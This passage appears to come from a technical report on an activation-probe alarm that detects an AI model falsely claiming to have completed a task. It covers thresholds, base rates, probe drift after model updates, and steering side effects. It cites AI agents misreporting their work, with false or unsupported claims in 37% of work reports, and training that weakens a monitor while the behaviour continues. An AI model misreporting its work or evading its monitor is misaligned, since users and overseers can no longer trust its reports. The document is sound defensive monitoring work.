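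The company compares this alarm with a probe on the whole layer and a classifier that uses only word counts. The word-count classifier is a strong baseline, since Advani's version distinguished false from true successes with an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks outside its training data. If the four-feature alarm can't beat it, the company should use the word-count classifier.

The final fit should use conversations from the live assistant. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used their probe to veto purchases by a shopping agent. When they fitted it on edited pairs, it vetoed 95% of purchases, and the agent's success rate fell from 8.5% to 2.5%. Fitting it instead on 480 states recorded from the same agent raised the success rate to 13.5%. Vetoing random purchases about as often gave only 4.5%, so the improvement depended on which purchases the probe vetoed. The company should run the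 same control, holding back random messages as often as the alarm does, to find out whether any improvement comes from the alarm's choices or just from the extra checking.

To allow 1% false alarms, the company scores 10,000 ordinary conversations that it has not used before and sets the threshold at the 100th-highest score. The true false-alarm rate is then probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. With only 1,000 conversations, the threshold would be the 10th-highest score, and the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. The company measures false alarms separately on honest failures and on the successful halves of the pairs, because false alarms are more likely there than in average traffic and an overall rate would hide the difference.

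The company could instead assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks 2. The company could give false alarms less weight because its alarm only triggers a check.

### Why the base rate matters

Suppose the alarm catches 90% of false successes at this threshold. If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that contain a false success, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

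$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The assistant has a million conversations a month, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) contain a false success. The alarm catches 900 of these, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 conversations, which is 9,990 false alarms. Only about 8% of alarms are correct, even though both error rates seem low.

| Where the alarm runs | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
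|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| All conversations, higher threshold | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| Only the 50,000 that contain a completion claim | 1% | 900 | 490 | 65% |

The second row assumes Gaussian scores with equal variance. Under that assumption, cutting false alarms tenfold loses about a fifth of the hits. The third row loses no hits, because a conversation without a completion claim can't contain a false success. But the company has to reset the threshold on those 50,000 conversations, since the original one would probably flag more than 1% of them.

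A hit rate of 90% with a 1% false alarm rate is also very ambitious, because it requires an AUROC of about 0.995 under the same Gaussian assumption. The best AUROC that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' probes achieved on phone screens with a claim of success was 0.79. At the same false alarm rate, an alarm with that AUROC would catch only about 12% of false successes, and about 1% of its alarms would be right.

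Whether 8% is good enough depends on how long each check takes. Yang and colleagues found that the agent took an average of 12.7 minutes to deal with a reporting problem after a user had challenged it. If each of the 900 true alarms saved that much time, the 10,890 checks would save time overall as long as each took less than about 63 seconds. The actual limit is probably lower, because the assistant still has to finish the work after an alarm.

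The base rate of 0.1% suits an assistant whose conversations mostly involve no task that could fail, but it would be far too low for a coding agent. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports. Their definition is broader than false success, but at that rate the same alarm would be right about 98% of the time. The company should estimate the base rate separately for each product by checking a random sample of conversations.

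### Which score for which purpose

Activation is most useful for finding candidates before there are any labels, since it needs only a few examples of the event or a search of feature names. Once the company has minimal pairs, it is better to search for features that separate them. This search finds "result doesn't match request", whose average activation of 0.9 would place it far down any list of features ranked by activation.

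For an alarm, the main criterion should be how well the whole combination of features separates held-out pairs, rather than how well each feature does alone. This is a good reason to keep "result doesn't match request" despite its lack of effect. But the separation also has to hold for new kinds of failure. The company can test this by, for example, leaving out every case with an empty result when fitting the alarm, then testing on those cases. "Error message" would probably do badly on them, because an empty result contains no error message to activate it.

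An explanation of an alarm should start with the features that raised the score in that conversation. To find them, the company multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the feature's activation and its average. It then checks what each feature responds to at that level of activation. If "amount of tool output" contributed most, the alarm may have gone off because the output was unusually short, which is a reason to suspect a false alarm.

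For an intervention, the company should use attribution to shortlist features and ablation or steering to choose among them. "Wrap up" is the best of the twelve to try if the goal is to reduce false claims. On its own, it would be nearly useless as an alarm, because the assistant also wraps up when it has finished the work properly. It should be added to the alarm only if it improves the combination of features on held-out tasks. That could happen if the other features detect the failure and "wrap up" helps predict whether the assistant will admit it.

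### When the model changes

Any update to the model can change the activations the alarm depends on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, then retested them after changing the models. After quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only about 2% of tests. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, it fell that much in 43% of tests, and about one test in seven left a probe with an AUROC below 0.70. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the cases checked, so the information was still there but in a different direction.

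An alarm can also fail while its AUROC stays the same. If an update raises every conversation's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more conversations cross the threshold. With Gaussian scores, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations turns a 1% false-alarm rate into 15%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost exactly this. They fixed a probe for harmful requests at 1% false alarms and tested it before and after public updates to several models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006. At that rate, the company would have about 151,000 false alarms a month instead of 9,990. In another test the probe missed more harmful requests, with its hit rate falling from 74% to 37%, and AUROC again hardly changed.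 Most of the increases in false alarms came when a base model, trained only to predict text, became a chat model. Updates to existing chat models caused fewer problems, but those tests also used a different input format.

To correct for this, the company keeps its 10,000 ordinary conversations, runs them through each new version of the model before release, and counts how many cross the old threshold. If the share has changed, it sets a new threshold on the new scores. When Shire and Kim did this in nine tests, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. The hit rate doesn't always recover, so the company also has to rescore its known false successes. Duan suggests repairing the probe by learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, which needs no labels and restored AUROC in every case that needed it. But Shire and Kim found that such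 maps often left the false-alarm rate far from its target, so the company has to check the threshold after this repair too.

Replacing the model usually means labelling new data and retraining the monitor. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that probes based on a difference of means carry over best when the company has only unlabelled text from the new model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training a model against its monitor can change what the monitor reads, so that the score falls while the behaviour continues.

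### When the same conversation gives a different score

An unchanged model can give slightly different activations on different servers, because the rounding in its sums depends on the number format and on how many requests the server processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) measured how often this changes a probe's verdict on three open models. It changed 0.076% of verdicts when the probe read the end of the prompt and 2.8% when it read the 20th token of the model's reply.

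The increase comes almost entirely from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the reply then develops differently. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the replies had diverged and about 0.15% where they matched. The changes went equally in both directions, so AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points, and a builder who watched only AUROC would not notice them.

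The false-success alarm is exposed to this problem because it reads the assistant's final message. An engineer would typically notice it when rerunning a flagged conversation and finding that the alarm does not go off. The company should save the assistant's exact text and score that, instead of generating a new reply. It should also record the server settings and test how often individual verdicts agree between set-ups. Khatri used film reviews and spam messages, and expects safety probes with low false-alarm rates to be more sensitive.

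### If an alarm triggers steering

The company might want to use the alarm to trigger steering, moving the assistant away from "wrap up" before it writes its message. At 8% precision, this would alter about 11 sound conversations for every false success. Steering could also affect more than the claim of completion, perhaps by making the assistant keep working after it has finished.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether a feature's side effects are predictable before anyone steers with it. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured two things. The first was stability, or whether the feature changed the output in the same way in different contexts:

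$$S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes in the scores of all possible next tokens in context $i$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average of these lists. A value of 1 means the changes always lie along the same line. The second measure was collateral spread, the number of other features in a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the change in the output.

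Duan then predicted both from statistics that require no steering, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction promotes or suppresses particular tokens. In all four models, these statistics predicted side effects better than the feature's activation strength did. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54) and had 13% less collateral spread. In Llama-3.1-8B, they had 26% less collateral spread but were not detectably more stable. Their stability in that model was only 0.22, so steering with one of them had quite different effects in different contexts. The most useful statistic varied by model.

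The company could use such predictions to choose between two features that reduce false claims equally well. It would still have to steer with the chosen feature on ordinary conversations and check that the assistant completes as many tasks as before.
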